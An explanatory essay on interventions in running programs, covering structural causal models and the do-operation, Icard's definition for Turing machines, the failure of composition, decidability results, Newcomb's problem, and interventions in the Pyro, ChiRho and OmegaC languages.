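# Interventions on Variables Inside Running Programs and Their Limits

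## Programs, runs and interventions

An intervention on a program sets a value inside the running program by hand and otherwise lets the run continue as before. Comparing the altered run with an ordinary one shows which later results depend on that value. Software engineers use interventions to track down faults, and researchers who study neural networks use them to learn what a particular internal value does. Statisticians use a closely related operation on systems of equations. Some philosophers who work on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, need a broader operation, because they ask what would happen if a whole procedure gave a different answer everywhere it is carried out. It is far from obvious that interventions can be extended this far, and the reason is easiest to see in a program short enough to read in full.

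### Programs, functions and instances

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. A run is one execution of the program from a given starting state. If the program contains nothing random, two runs from the same starting state are identical at every step.

A variable is a named slot that holds a value, which can change during a run. The instruction `price = 20` puts 20 into the slot called `price`, and a later instruction `price = price + 5` raises it to 25. In a program, the equals sign means that the computer works out the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left, so `price = price + 5` is a valid instruction even though it would have no solution as an algebraic equation.

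A function is a named piece of a program that computes a value and returns it. The programmer defines the function once and then calls it wherever the program needs the value. A call is written as the function's name followed by round brackets, so `A()` is a call to a function named A that takes no inputs. When a run reaches a call, the computer executes the function's definition and uses the returned value in place of the call.

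One definition can therefore correspond to many events in a run. An instance of a function is one place and time in a run at which the computer evaluates the function. A program that calls a sales-tax function once for each of three purchases has one definition and three instances. Most instances are calls, but a programmer might also copy the tax arithmetic into another part of the program. Running that copy would also be an instance, though a search for calls would miss it.

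### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, in which each equation gives the variable's value in terms of other variables and some background factor from outside the model. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training course. L stands for a person's education and motivation, A for whether the person enrols, and Y for how the person later fares on the job market:

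```
L = f_L(e_L)
A = f_A(L, e_A)
Y = f_Y(L, A, e_Y)
```

Each f is a function, and the e terms cover whatever the model leaves out, such as luck or the state of the local economy. Motivated people may enrol more often, and they may also find work more often whether or not they take the course.

Structural equations have a direction, as program instructions do. The left-hand side gets its value from the right-hand side. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y, related by y = βx + u, where u collects the other influences on the symptom. Algebra also permits x = (y − u)/β, but anyone who read that as a causal equation would conclude that the symptom causes the disease.

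To intervene on A is to strike out the equation for A and put a constant in its place. The usual notation is do(A = 1), and the result is a new model:

```
L = f_L(e_L)
A = 1
Y = f_Y(L, 1, e_Y)
```

The other equations and the background factors stay the same. The probability of an outcome under the intervention is defined as the ordinary probability of that outcome in the new model.

Values further downstream can still change, through every path in the equations. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives a hiring example in which a candidate's gender T affects work experience X, and both affect the evaluation Y. The equations are X = αT + U_X and Y = X + βT + U_Y. Changing T from 0 to 1 by intervention changes the evaluation by α + β, because part of the effect passes through experience. An analyst who compared candidates with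 equal experience would get only β.

All this depends on the remaining equations staying the same, an assumption called autonomy. Wang and colleagues point out that it can fail. For example, imposing a treatment might change how patients report their condition, and then the old equation for the outcome would no longer hold. The remaining instructions in a program are readable, which removes much of this doubt, but not all of it.

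### Setting a value and observing it

Conditioning on A = 1 means looking only at the cases in which A turned out to be 1. It is easy to confuse with intervening, but the two can give very different results, as some invented numbers for the training course show.

Suppose that half the population is motivated, and that 80% of motivated people enrol in a course, compared with 20% of the rest. An unmotivated person who skips the course has a 30% chance of finding work. Motivation adds 40 percentage points to that chance, and the course adds 10. Four in five of those who enrol are motivated, so 72% of enrollees find work, compared with 38% of those who don't enrol, an observed gap of 34 points. If people were assigned to the course regardless of what they want, 60% would find work if everyone attended and 50% if nobody did. The course therefore raises employment by 10 points, and the other 24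 points of the observed gap arise because motivated people are more likely to enrol.

The two calculations differ in whether they keep the equation for A. Conditioning keeps it and selects the people for whom it produced a 1, so their enrolment is evidence about their motivation. The do-operation removes the equation, so enrolment no longer provides that evidence.

Observing a variable and setting it sometimes lead to the same prediction. Pearl shows that this holds for Y in a chain where Z influences X and X influences Y, with independent background factors. But observing X is usually evidence about Z, while setting X leaves the probabilities for Z unchanged.

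In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard extends conditioning and intervention to programs. Icard treats a program as a simulation model that starts with some values in its variables and changes them step by step until it halts. Conditioning means keeping only the runs that end in a certain way, while intervening means fixing a variable at a chosen value for the whole run, so that later attempts to write to it have no effect.

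When a program's starting state is known and nothing in it is random, one altered run shows both the average effect of a change and the effect it would have had in a particular case. Statisticians have to separate these two questions when chance is involved. Suppose a player can win $10,000 by correctly calling a coin toss, guesses heads and loses. Wang and colleagues explain that, on average, guessing heads instead of tails makes no difference. Given that this player guessed heads and lost, however, guessing tails would have been worth $10,000. The first answer averages over the possible results of the toss, while the second takes account of how the coin fell. In a program with no randomness and a known starting state, each change has only one possible result, so the two answers are the same.

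### The prediction program

The following program has an agent, a predictor and two boxes. The open box always contains 1,000. The closed box contains either 1,000,000 or nothing, depending on the predictor's forecast of the agent's choice. The number 1 stands for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both.

```
1  function A():  return 1
2  function P():  return A()
3  forecast = P()
4  if forecast is 1 then box = 1000000
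5  otherwise box = 0
6  a = A()
7  if a is 2 then return box + 1000
8  otherwise return box
```

Lines 1 and 2 only define functions, so nothing is computed until line 3. A() represents the agent's way of choosing, which here just returns 1. P() is the predictor, which in this basic version calls A() and returns the result as its forecast. The closed box already has its contents when line 6 produces the agent's actual choice.

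Without an intervention, line 3 calls P(), which calls A(), which returns 1. The forecast is 1 and the box receives 1,000,000. Line 6 calls A() again and stores 1 in `a`. The program skips line 7 and returns 1,000,000.

Fixing the variable `a` to 2 leaves lines 3 to 5 unchanged, because they don't mention `a`. At line 6 the computer calls A() and gets 1, but storing 1 in `a` has no effect. Because `a` is still 2, line 7 adds the money in the open box and returns 1,001,000. The agent has taken both boxes after P() forecast that it would take one. P()'s forecast is wrong in this run, even though P() calls the function whose output it forecasts.

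Overriding the function gives a different result. This intervention replaces only line 1, so that every call to A() returns 2. P() now returns 2, the box stays empty, and line 6 stores 2 in `a`. The program returns 1,000.

| | forecast | closed box | a | program returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched run | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Variable `a` fixed to 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,001,000 |
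| Function A() overridden to return 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |

Both altered runs seem to show what would happen if the agent took both boxes, but their results differ by 1,000,000. Fixing `a` is the do-operation applied to a single line. The same operation can reproduce the override only if it is also used to fix `forecast` to 2. (Fixing `forecast` alone gives the worst result, because the box is empty, the agent takes only that box, and the program returns 0.) So the override amounts to a coordinated set of fixings that covers each instance of A(), and whoever carries it out needs to know where those instances are.

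In these eight lines, this causes no trouble because both instances are calls that lead back to line 1. But if P() had its own code that duplicated the work of A() without calling it, replacing line 1 would leave the forecast at 1. Fixing a variable is a well-defined operation that requires a name, a value and a run. Is there an equally well-defined operation on what a function returns, wherever any code computes it?

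### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have a reason to want one, because the prediction program is a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment devised by William Newcomb and first analysed in print by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the problem in *Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. It has already either filled the closed box or kept it empty, and has left. The agent must now decide whether to take only the closed box or both boxes.

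Causal decision theory ranks acts by the effects of intervening on them. The chance that the box is full is the same for either act, so taking both boxes yields 1,000 more. In the program, this means comparing 1,000,000 with 1,001,000. But an agent who reasons this way is easy to predict and typically gets 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which the agent instead considers what would follow if its decision function had a different output. The forecast then changes with the act, as it does under the override. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 990,000 and taking both has one of 11,000.

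Conditioning on the act yields these same two figures, and evidential decision theory recommends one box on that basis. Simple conditioning can't replace a new operation, though, because it goes wrong when a correlation doesn't come from anyone computing the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers in that world get cancer far more often, so an agent who simply conditions will give up smoking for no benefit. (More elaborate versions of evidential decision theory avoid this result.) Functional decision theory needs an operation that changes the forecast in Newcomb's problem but doesn't change the lesion.

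MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare decision theories by adding a variable for the agent's decision rule, upstream of both the act and the prediction. Evidential theorists condition on the act, causal theorists intervene on the act, and functional theorists intervene on the rule. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) similarly includes a variable for the agent's decision theory. If the predictor can detect traces of that theory in the agent's eye movements or neural activity, for example, the prediction can remain accurate even when somebody changes the theory from outside. An ordinary do-operation is enough in that case, because a physical cause links the agent to the prediction. Functional decision theory is also meant to cover systems linked only by computing the same thing. MacDermott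 and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the results of that kind of intervention from observation and experiment.

Even a convinced two-boxer can ask whether this operation exists, and the question is sharper for programs than for people. Writing Newcomb's problem as code goes back at least to *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it. In the post, a world program computes an outcome and contains the agent's program. It calls `agent()` twice, once to fill the box and once to choose. The agent searches for proofs about what each of its possible outputs would imply. A commenter asked what this added to the much simpler method of replacing every call to `agent()` with a constant, running the result, and keeping the constant that gives the best outcome. cousin_it admitted that it added little unless the world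 program calls some other function that provably returns the same value as `agent()`.

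## Fixing a variable for a whole run

The effect of fixing `a` to 2 in the prediction program was easy to see because that program has eight lines and runs from top to bottom. A general definition also has to cover programs that loop, overwrite their own variables or never stop. Icard gives such a definition, which Ibeling and Icard (2018) then use in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* to work out which laws govern statements of the form "if this were so, that would be so" when a program determines whether they are true.

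### The definition

Icard's definition is for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite table of instructions and an endless tape of squares that they read and write one at a time. Any ordinary program has a Turing machine that does the same work, so the definition doesn't exclude any of them. Icard reserves one tape for the program's endless list of variables, X0, X1, X2 and so on. Each variable holds a whole number, and only finitely many start with a value other than 0. The starting values are the program's input, and the values on the tape when the machine halts are its output.

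To fix some of the variables at chosen values, Icard rewrites the program in two steps:

1. New instructions at the very beginning write the chosen values onto the tape.
2. A new check before every original instruction finds out whether the current square belongs to a fixed variable. If it doesn't, the instruction runs as before. If it does, the machine carries out the rest of the instruction but leaves the square unchanged.

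The result is another program, which runs as usual and can still read the fixed variables at any point. An intervention is therefore a procedure that a computer could carry out to turn one program text into another.

Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026) use a narrower operation in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*. They describe a computation by equations that give each variable's next value in terms of the previous values. Their interventions set a variable at one numbered step, after which its equation applies again. This suits faults such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If a variable's equation always gives 1, a finite list of these interventions can hold the variable at 0 for any finite number of steps, but not forever. To hold it there forever, they would have to replace the equation itself, which they suggest as a way of modelling software patches. Under Icard's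 definition, a single operation holds the variable at 0 for the whole run, so the user doesn't need to know how many steps the run will take.

### Direct causes

Icard uses this operation to say when one variable in a program is a direct cause of another. Xi is a direct cause of Xj if there are two interventions that

- both fix every variable except Xj,
- differ only in the value they give to Xi, and
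- lead to different final values of Xj.

Fixing all the other variables blocks indirect effects. If Xi affects Xj only through a third variable, changing Xi has no effect on Xj while that third variable is fixed.

Suppose the prediction program also stores the amount it returns in a variable called `result`. Then `forecast` is a direct cause of `box`, and both `box` and `a` are direct causes of `result`. `forecast` is not a direct cause of `result`, because it makes no difference to `result` once `box` is fixed. The graph has no arrows into `forecast` or `a`, because their values come from function calls and no variable stands for A().

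The graph is easy to draw here, but no method can draw it for every program. Icard proves that direct causation is only semi-decidable, which means a search can confirm it whenever it is present but can't always rule it out. The search goes through all pairs of interventions of the right kind, running each pair for a few steps before adding more pairs and returning to the earlier ones. It eventually finds a pair that gives different values of Xj if one exists, and otherwise runs forever.

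Icard shows that no other method would do better by building a program that runs another program on the value in X1 and writes the answer to X2. X1 is a direct cause of X2 exactly when the inner program's answer varies with its input. A general test for direct causation could therefore be used to test whether any program computes a constant function, which is known to be impossible.

Icard also asks which graphs can arise from programs. A graph is computably enumerable if some program can list its arrows one after another, perhaps forever. The search just described lists the arrows of any program's causal graph, so every such graph is computably enumerable. Icard proves the converse, that every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program.

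The proof constructs a program that finds the first two nonzero variables, Xi and Xj, with i < j. If Xi is greater than 1, the program lists the arrows of the desired graph until it finds one from Xi to Xj, then copies Xi into Xj and halts. If Xi is exactly 1, it looks for an arrow from Xj to Xi instead and copies Xj into Xi. To show that an arrow is present, we start the variable at its head with the value 1 and set the variable at its tail to 2 in one run and 3 in another. The program copies the tail's value into the head, so the head's final value differs between the runs. If the arrow isn't in the graph, the program searches forever and copies nothing. The graph can be any that a program can list, so it can contain loops, which many structural causal models forbid.

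### Alf, Bea and Cam

One small program with a loop in its graph shows that fixing a variable follows different laws in programs than in structural causal models. Icard illustrates the program with a story. If Alf were in trouble, the neighbours Bea and Cam would each want to help, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. Each checks once what the other is doing, gets ready, and then sets off without checking again.

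A stands for Alf being in trouble, B for Bea going to help and C for Cam going. D and E stand for Bea's and Cam's intentions to go. All five variables start at 0.

```
1  if A is 1 and C is 0 then D = 1
2  if A is 1 and B is 0 then E = 1
3  B = D
4  C = E
```

Here is what happens with only A fixed at 1, and with A and B both fixed at 1:

| | A fixed at 1 | A and B fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B, C, D and E are 0 | B is 1; C, D and E are 0 |
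| Line 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| Line 2 | E becomes 1 | E stays 0, because B is 1 |
| Line 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| Line 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home.

The second intervention fixes B at 1, the value B reaches in the first run anyway, but it still changes the outcome for Cam because B is 1 sooner. When only A is fixed, B becomes 1 at line 3, after line 2 has read it, whereas fixing B as well makes it 1 before line 2 reads it. Ignoring later writes to B makes no difference here, since line 3 would only have replaced a 1 with a 1.

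This can't happen in a structural causal model. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* lists composition as one of the laws of such models. If fixing A would make both B and C true, then fixing A and B together would make C true. Suppose the equations with A set to 1 have a solution in which B and C are also 1. If we replace B's equation with B = 1, that solution still satisfies every equation. When the new set has only one solution, this must be it, so C is still 1.

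Philosophers who explain conditionals by comparing possible situations accept the same principle. They consider the situations where A holds, pick out those most similar to the actual one, and count "if A, then C" as true when C holds in all of them. If B also holds in all of them, they are the most similar situations where A and B both hold, so "if A and B, then C" is true too.

The same four lines also break reversibility, another law on Halpern's list. With A fixed at 1, fixing B at 1 makes C equal 0, and fixing C at 0 makes B equal 1. Reversibility then requires C to be 0 when only A is fixed, but the program ends with C at 1.

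### The objection from time

A natural objection is that the example uses B for two things, and that the puzzle disappears once they are separated. At line 2, B records whether Bea is already on the way, and at the end it records whether Bea went at all. Halpern describes a general method for separating such uses, which replaces each variable with a series of copies, one for each moment, and lets each copy depend only on earlier ones.

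In this program, we need only B0 and C0 for the values before line 3, and B1 and C1 for the values at the end. With A fixed at 1, B0 is 0, while B1 and C1 are both 1. Fixing B1 at 1 as well changes nothing, as composition requires. Fixing B0 at 1 does keep Cam at home, but composition doesn't cover that case, because B0 was 0 when only A was fixed.

Ibeling and Icard accept that time labels block the example, but reply that demanding them everywhere would be too strict and that people who work with structural causal models don't usually do so. Sometimes nobody can supply the labels. They imagine a program that generates pictures, with a user who can't see inside it and so can't add time labels. Asked for a cityscape, the program might produce one with blue sky and clouds, but asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it might leave the clouds out.

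That is a good reply for everyday speech and for programs that nobody can read. It is weaker when the program's text is available, as with the prediction program. But even with time labels, composition fails for fixing a variable for a whole run. The labels show that it fails because fixing B for the whole run sets both B0 and B1, and only B1 had the value 1 without the intervention. An engineer who fixes a variable at its final value therefore can't assume that the rest of the run will stay the same.

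### The laws that remain

Ibeling and Icard use a small formal language to determine which laws remain if composition fails. In it, α stands for a list of variables and the values at which to fix them, and β stands for any statement about the values at the end of a run. When the variables are fixed as α specifies, [α]β means that every run that halts ends with β true, and ⟨α⟩β means that at least one run halts with β true.

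The difference between "every" and "at least one" matters when a program is non-deterministic or never halts. A non-deterministic program can have several runs from the same starting state, because at some points more than one next step is possible. If α never halts, [α]β is true for every β, since there is no halting run to serve as a counterexample, while ⟨α⟩β is false.

Alongside the ordinary rules of propositional logic, and a rule that lets the reader replace β with anything that follows from it, Ibeling and Icard use four axioms:

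| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | [α]α | Fixed variables end the run with the values at which they were fixed. | All |
| K | [α](β → γ) → ([α]β → [α]γ) | If fixing α guarantees that β implies γ, and also guarantees β, then it guarantees γ. | All |
| F | ⟨α⟩β → [α]β | If one halting run ends with β, they all do. | Deterministic |
| D | [α]β → ⟨α⟩β | If every halting run ends with β, there is at least one such run. | Those that halt on every input under every intervention |

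R and K together yield exactly the statements that are true of all programs. Adding F yields exactly those true of all deterministic programs, adding D does the same for programs that always halt, and adding both does so for deterministic programs that always halt. Ibeling and Icard show that the results are the same for programs with limited memory, so the weakness of the logic doesn't come from unlimited memory.

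All four axioms have counterparts among those that Halpern and Peters (2021) give for structural causal models in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*. R corresponds to their axiom of effectiveness, D to the requirement of at least one outcome, and F to the requirement of at most one. Programs lack composition and the laws that go with it. Composition fails even for deterministic programs that always halt, the best-behaved class in the table, because the Alf program belongs to that class.

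Adding chance to a program doesn't change much. In *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, Ibeling (2018) gives the machine an extra tape of coin flips to read. Once the flips are settled, the run is deterministic, so every law that holds for all deterministic programs holds for it too. The probability of a statement then comes from counting the sequences of flips that make it true. In an example from Icard, a hare chases a tortoise by occasional random jumps and has about a 36% chance of being level or ahead at the second step. Fixing the hare's position after the first step at 1 lowers the chance to about 21%, because it rules out long first jumps.

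### Hard to check, easier to satisfy

The obvious way to find out whether ⟨α⟩β is true of a particular program is to fix α, run the program and check whether β holds when it halts. This gives the answer if the program does halt. But if it is still running after a year, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever halt.

No other method can fill the gap. Take any program Q, and build a new one that runs Q on squares that α doesn't touch, then makes β true and halts. For the new program, ⟨α⟩β is true exactly when Q halts, so a general test for such statements would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Ibeling and Icard prove that the question is undecidable for every α and β that don't contradict each other. (If they do contradict each other, the answer is always no.)

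Gladyshev and colleagues find the same boundary. In their framework, it is decidable whether one variable's value at a given step causes another's at a given later step, because only finitely many steps need checking. The question becomes undecidable if the second value need only occur eventually.

Ibeling and Icard also ask whether any program makes a given statement true. This question is decidable, even though there are infinitely many programs to try and no general way to check even one of them. They show that it is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. Finding values that satisfy an ordinary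 logical formula is also NP-complete, so reasoning about interventions on programs in general is no harder than that.

The trick is to look only at programs of one very simple kind. Such a program begins by finding out which variables an intervention is holding fixed, which it can do by trying to change each one and reading it back. It then looks up what to do. For the two statements about Alf's neighbours, the lookup table could be this:

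```
if only A is fixed, at 1, then B = 1 and C = 1
if only A and B are fixed, both at 1, then C = 0
```

Ibeling and Icard show that if any program satisfies a statement about interventions, then so does one with a separate entry for each intervention the statement mentions, and that the length of this program grows at most with the cube of the statement's length. Each entry writes down the required values, chooses among several sets of values, or loops forever. Checking the program is quick because its behaviour under each intervention can be read directly from its text.

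The method can fail when the list of statements is infinite. Let f be a function that no program can compute and that never returns its own input. Suppose the list states, for each number n, that fixing X_n at 1 makes X_f(n) equal to 1 and leaves every other variable at 0. A lookup table can satisfy any finite selection of these statements, but no program can satisfy them all, because it would then compute f.

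### Programs that behave like equations

Lookup tables make it easy to satisfy a statement, but they are odd models of causes because their behaviour depends on whether somebody has intervened, which a structural equation's can't. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, illustrate this with a game in which one of two shells hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. She wins only if she picks the shell with the dollar. Both shells end up turned over whether or not she wins, so no equation can give the winnings in terms of the two shells alone. The modeller has to add a variable for Suzy's choice.

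*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) identifies a class of programs that do behave like structural equations. These programs are deterministic and must meet several conditions. Each has infinitely many variables, which all start out blank. The program fills them in one by one and doesn't need to halt, as long as every variable eventually gets a value.

It does its rough work on a separate tape and may write to each variable only once. This rules out an instruction such as `price = price + 5`, as well as the Alf program as it stands, where B and C start at 0 and later become 1.

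Writing only once isn't enough to restore composition, because a program can still check whether a variable is blank:

```
1  if B is blank then C = 1, otherwise C = 0
2  B = 1
```

Without intervention, this program sets both B and C to 1, but when B is fixed at 1, it sets C to 0. Ibeling and Icard exclude such programs by requiring that fixing variables at the values they would have had anyway makes no difference to the result. They call programs that meet this condition functional. The condition is very close to assuming composition outright, so it is not surprising that composition holds again for functional programs.

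The variables must also have a causal order, meaning that some computable rule gives each variable a whole number so that it influences only variables with higher numbers. A currency converter that has a box for euros and a box for dollars, and fills in whichever is blank (or puts 0 in both if both are), fails this requirement because each box can influence the other. It fails even though it writes to each box once and fixing either box at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. The requirement also excludes chains of influence that go back without a beginning. Peters and Halpern give the example X1 = X2, X2 = X3 and so on forever, which contains no loop but has two solutions, with every variable at 0 or every variable at 1.

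Finally, the program must give every variable a value under every intervention that a computer could carry out. This excludes programs that crash or get stuck when somebody fixes a variable at certain values. Ibeling and Icard report that without this condition, every set of equations that is sometimes undefined still has a matching program, but some programs have no matching equations.

Ibeling and Icard prove that each remaining program has a matching structural causal model with computable equations and a causal order, and that each such model has a matching program. A program and a model match if they give the same values under every computable intervention.

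The proof constructs a program from equations and equations from a program. The program built from equations goes through the variables one at a time and computes each from its equation. If the equation needs an earlier variable that is still blank, the program computes that one first. This recursion ends because each step moves to a variable with a smaller number in the causal order. A fixed variable is never blank, so the program skips it. In the other direction, the equation for each variable X gives the first value the program writes to X when all the other variables are fixed at their given values.

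Composition then holds for these programs, along with an axiom that forbids circles of influence. Deciding whether some model satisfies a statement remains NP-complete. Ibeling and Icard's later paper, *Probabilistic Reasoning Across the Causal Hierarchy*, gives axioms for reasoning with probabilities that are complete for both structural causal models and probabilistic programs.

The prediction program fits the 2019 conditions once its unused variables are filled with zeros. It writes to each variable once, never reads one before writing to it, and always finishes. The construction turns it into these equations:

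```
forecast = 1
box = 1000000 if forecast is 1, otherwise 0
a = 1
result = box + 1000 if a is 2, otherwise box
```

If line 2 of the original program is changed so that P() returns 1 without calling A(), the new program produces the same four equations. Fixing any combination of variables therefore has the same results in both programs. But overriding A() to return 2 empties the box only in the original program, because the new program's forecast doesn't depend on A(). So even all the results of fixing variables don't determine what an override would do, because that also depends on how the code computes each value.

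## How programming languages carry out an intervention

Icard's definition adds a check before every instruction of a Turing machine, which is convenient for proofs but would be clumsy in real software. Programmers who want answers to what-if questions often use probabilistic programming languages. A program in such a language describes a process that includes random draws, and the language computes the probability of each result given the evidence the user supplies. Designers of these languages have implemented interventions in three main ways. They intercept a statement when a run reaches it, change a variable's definition wherever the run has stored it, or edit the program's text before the run begins.

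### Intercepting a statement

Pyro, a probabilistic language built on Python, gives each random draw a name. Here is a two-line model from its documentation, slightly simplified:

```
z = sample("z", Normal(x, s))
return z ** 2
```

The first line draws a number from a bell curve with mean x and standard deviation s, and the second returns its square. To fix z at 1, the user wraps the model in a handler, code that runs each time the model reaches a `sample` statement. The user gives the handler a list of names and values. If the current statement's name is on the list, the handler supplies the listed value instead of a random draw. The model then returns 1 for any x and s, without any change to its code.

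The handler also draws a fresh value under the old name, but the rest of the model never uses this value. It records what z would have been without the intervention. A medical researcher could use it to ask how patients who would have chosen one treatment would do if a doctor imposed another.

Pyro's handler accepts only numbers and arrays of numbers, and it can act only on sampling statements, because an ordinary line such as `y = z + 1` has no name for it to match. Basis' *Design Notes* call this too limited for most causal problems and describe an extension of Pyro, now called ChiRho, that treats an intervention as an operation on a value. The programmer writes `intervene(value, change)`, where the change is either a replacement or a function to apply to the old value. The handler determines the effect. One handler ignores every intervention, another applies them all, and a third carries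 both the original and the altered value through the rest of the run, so that a single run produces both the factual and the counterfactual result.

### Changing stored definitions

Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, introduce a language called OmegaC with its own `do` operator. In OmegaC, `y | do(x → -1)` means the value y would have had if x had been defined as −1. One of their examples is this short program:

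```
let x = 0
let y = x + 1
y + (y | do(x → -1))
```

The first y on the last line is 1. If x were −1, y would be 0, so the program should return 1 + 0 = 1.

Most languages would get this wrong because they evaluate eagerly. They compute x + 1 when they reach the second line and store the result, 1, in y. After that, y has no connection to x, so changing x to −1 on the third line leaves y at 1, and the program returns 2.

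OmegaC evaluates lazily, which means that it stores the formula for y and computes it only when something needs the value. Together with the formula, it stores the definitions of the variables that the formula mentions. Programmers call this package a closure. The run goes as follows:

1. OmegaC stores the definition of x, which is 0.
2. It stores a closure for y, containing the formula x + 1 and the definition x = 0.
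3. To evaluate the first y, it opens the closure and computes 0 + 1 = 1.
4. To evaluate the `do` expression, it copies all the stored definitions. In the copy, it changes x to −1 in the main list and also inside y's closure.
5. It evaluates the second y using the copy and gets −1 + 1 = 0.
6. It adds 1 and 0 and returns 1.

Step 4 is important because if OmegaC changed x only in the main list, y's closure would still contain x = 0, and the second y would come out as 1. Tavares and colleagues call the change inside closures retroactive updating. It also applies to closures within closures, so it affects values that depend on x only through a long series of other variables.

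### Combining an intervention with evidence

Counterfactual questions usually start from something that has already happened. In another example from Tavares and colleagues, a player picks a number c, and the computer then draws a number ω at random from 0 to 6. The player wins if the two numbers differ by at most 1. If the player picked 1 and lost, the counterfactual question is how likely it is that picking 4 would have won.

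The loss rules out 0, 1 and 2, so ω must be 3, 4, 5 or 6, each with probability 1/4. Picking 4 wins against 3, 4 and 5 but loses against 6, so the answer is 3/4. Without the evidence of the loss, it would be 3/7.

If x stands for the result of the game, the question in OmegaC looks roughly like this:

```
(x | do(c → 4)) | x is a loss
```

The part in brackets recomputes the result with c set to 4. The evidence on the right still refers to the real game, in which c was 1. Both parts use the same ω, so the loss in the real game provides information about the imaginary one. If `do` applied to the whole line, c would be 4 in the evidence as well. The question would then be about a player who picked 4 and lost, and the chance of a win would be 0.

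The same pattern works in much larger programs. Tavares and colleagues also simulate a driver who hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. They condition the simulation on a frame of camera footage, then set the car's speed to the legal limit, and find that the driver would probably still have crashed.

An intervention can change which statements a program runs, so the counterfactual run may include random draws that the factual run never made. OmegaC identifies each variable by its place in the program's structure, so that draws common to both runs keep the same values.

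### Why `do` is not an abbreviation

Tavares and colleagues prove that `do` cannot be added to OmegaC as a macro, an abbreviation that the computer replaces in place with a longer piece of ordinary code. They use a method devised by the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen, which is to find two pieces of code that behave identically in every program without `do` but differently in some program with it. If `do` were a macro, replacing it with its full code would turn that program into one without `do` in which the two pieces still behaved differently, which is a contradiction.

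Their two pieces of code amount to `late` and `early` below:

```
function late(f):      return the function g(x) = f(0)
function early(f):     return constant(f(0))
function constant(k):  return the function g(x) = k
```

Both `late` and `early` take a function f and return a function g that ignores its input and returns f(0). Now let f return the value of a variable p, which is 0 when the program builds g. The program then calls g inside an intervention that sets p to 1. The g built by `late` looks up p during this call and returns 1. But `early` had to compute f(0) while building g to pass it to `constant`, so its g returns 0.

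The theorem rules out only local replacements, not rewriting a whole program. Tavares and colleagues suggest whole-program rewriting for languages such as Python, where a program can read a function's source text, alter it and run the result.

### Editing the text

Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, had already built interventions as programs that edit other programs. They wanted to know whether a student's belief in her own ability affects her success in a research project. One of their candidate models, with the names spelled out, is:

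```
skill ~ normal(m, s)
belief ~ normal(skill, t)
score = skill * p + belief * q
success ~ bernoulli(1 / (1 + exp(-score)))
```

The sign `~` means that the variable gets its value from a random draw. The last line makes success more likely as the score rises. In the rival model, the score depends on skill alone. The models are hard to tell apart by observation, because skilled students tend both to believe in themselves and to succeed.

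An editing function replaces every assignment to `belief` in the program's text with `belief = 5`. This models a pill that sets the student's confidence to a fixed level. Other edits leave part of the original mechanism in place. Encouragement from an adviser adds 3 to the mean of `belief`, which still depends on skill. A test of the student's skills adds 2 to the mean of `skill` and divides the spread of `belief` by 100, because she now knows how good she is.

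Witty and colleagues simulated ten students under each of these three interventions and ten without any, using a model in which belief does have an effect. Their method gave this effect a low probability when it used only the data from the ten students without an intervention. The probability rose as they added data from the interventions.

Fixing a variable in Icard's sense also changes the value it has before its first assignment, which editing its assignments does not do. In the program about Alf's neighbours, suppose A starts at 1 and an editor changes line 3 from `B = D` to `B = 1`. B is still 0 when line 2 reads it, so Cam forms the intention to go, and both neighbours end up going. Icard's operation sets B to 1 from the start, so Cam stays at home.

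### Loops, functions and values without names

The three methods also differ in what the user can pick out. For example, a weather model might have one statement that draws the day's temperature and a loop that runs this statement once for each day of a week. A Pyro programmer would normally give each day's draw its own name, such as `temp1` or `temp2`, and could then fix Tuesday's temperature alone. Witty and colleagues' editing function would find only one statement in the program's text, and replacing it would fix the temperature on all seven days. To change only Tuesday, the user would have to write an edit that adds a test for the day.

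Tavares and colleagues run into a similar difficulty with a model of a diabetic patient's blood sugar. A function computes the patient's state step by step and keeps it in a local variable, which `do` can't reach. So they make the function call a second one, τ, at every step, which normally returns the state unchanged. To find out what an extra meal would have done, they use `do` to replace τ with a function that adds food at one chosen time and returns the state unchanged at all others.

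This works because an OmegaC variable can hold a function as well as a number. If somebody translated the prediction program into OmegaC, `do` could either fix the variable `a` at 2 or replace A with a function that always returns 2. In the second case, retroactive updating would also change A inside P's closure, so the forecast would change along with the choice. In ChiRho, by contrast, applying `intervene` to a function intervenes on the sampling statements inside it and keeps the rest of its code, according to Basis.

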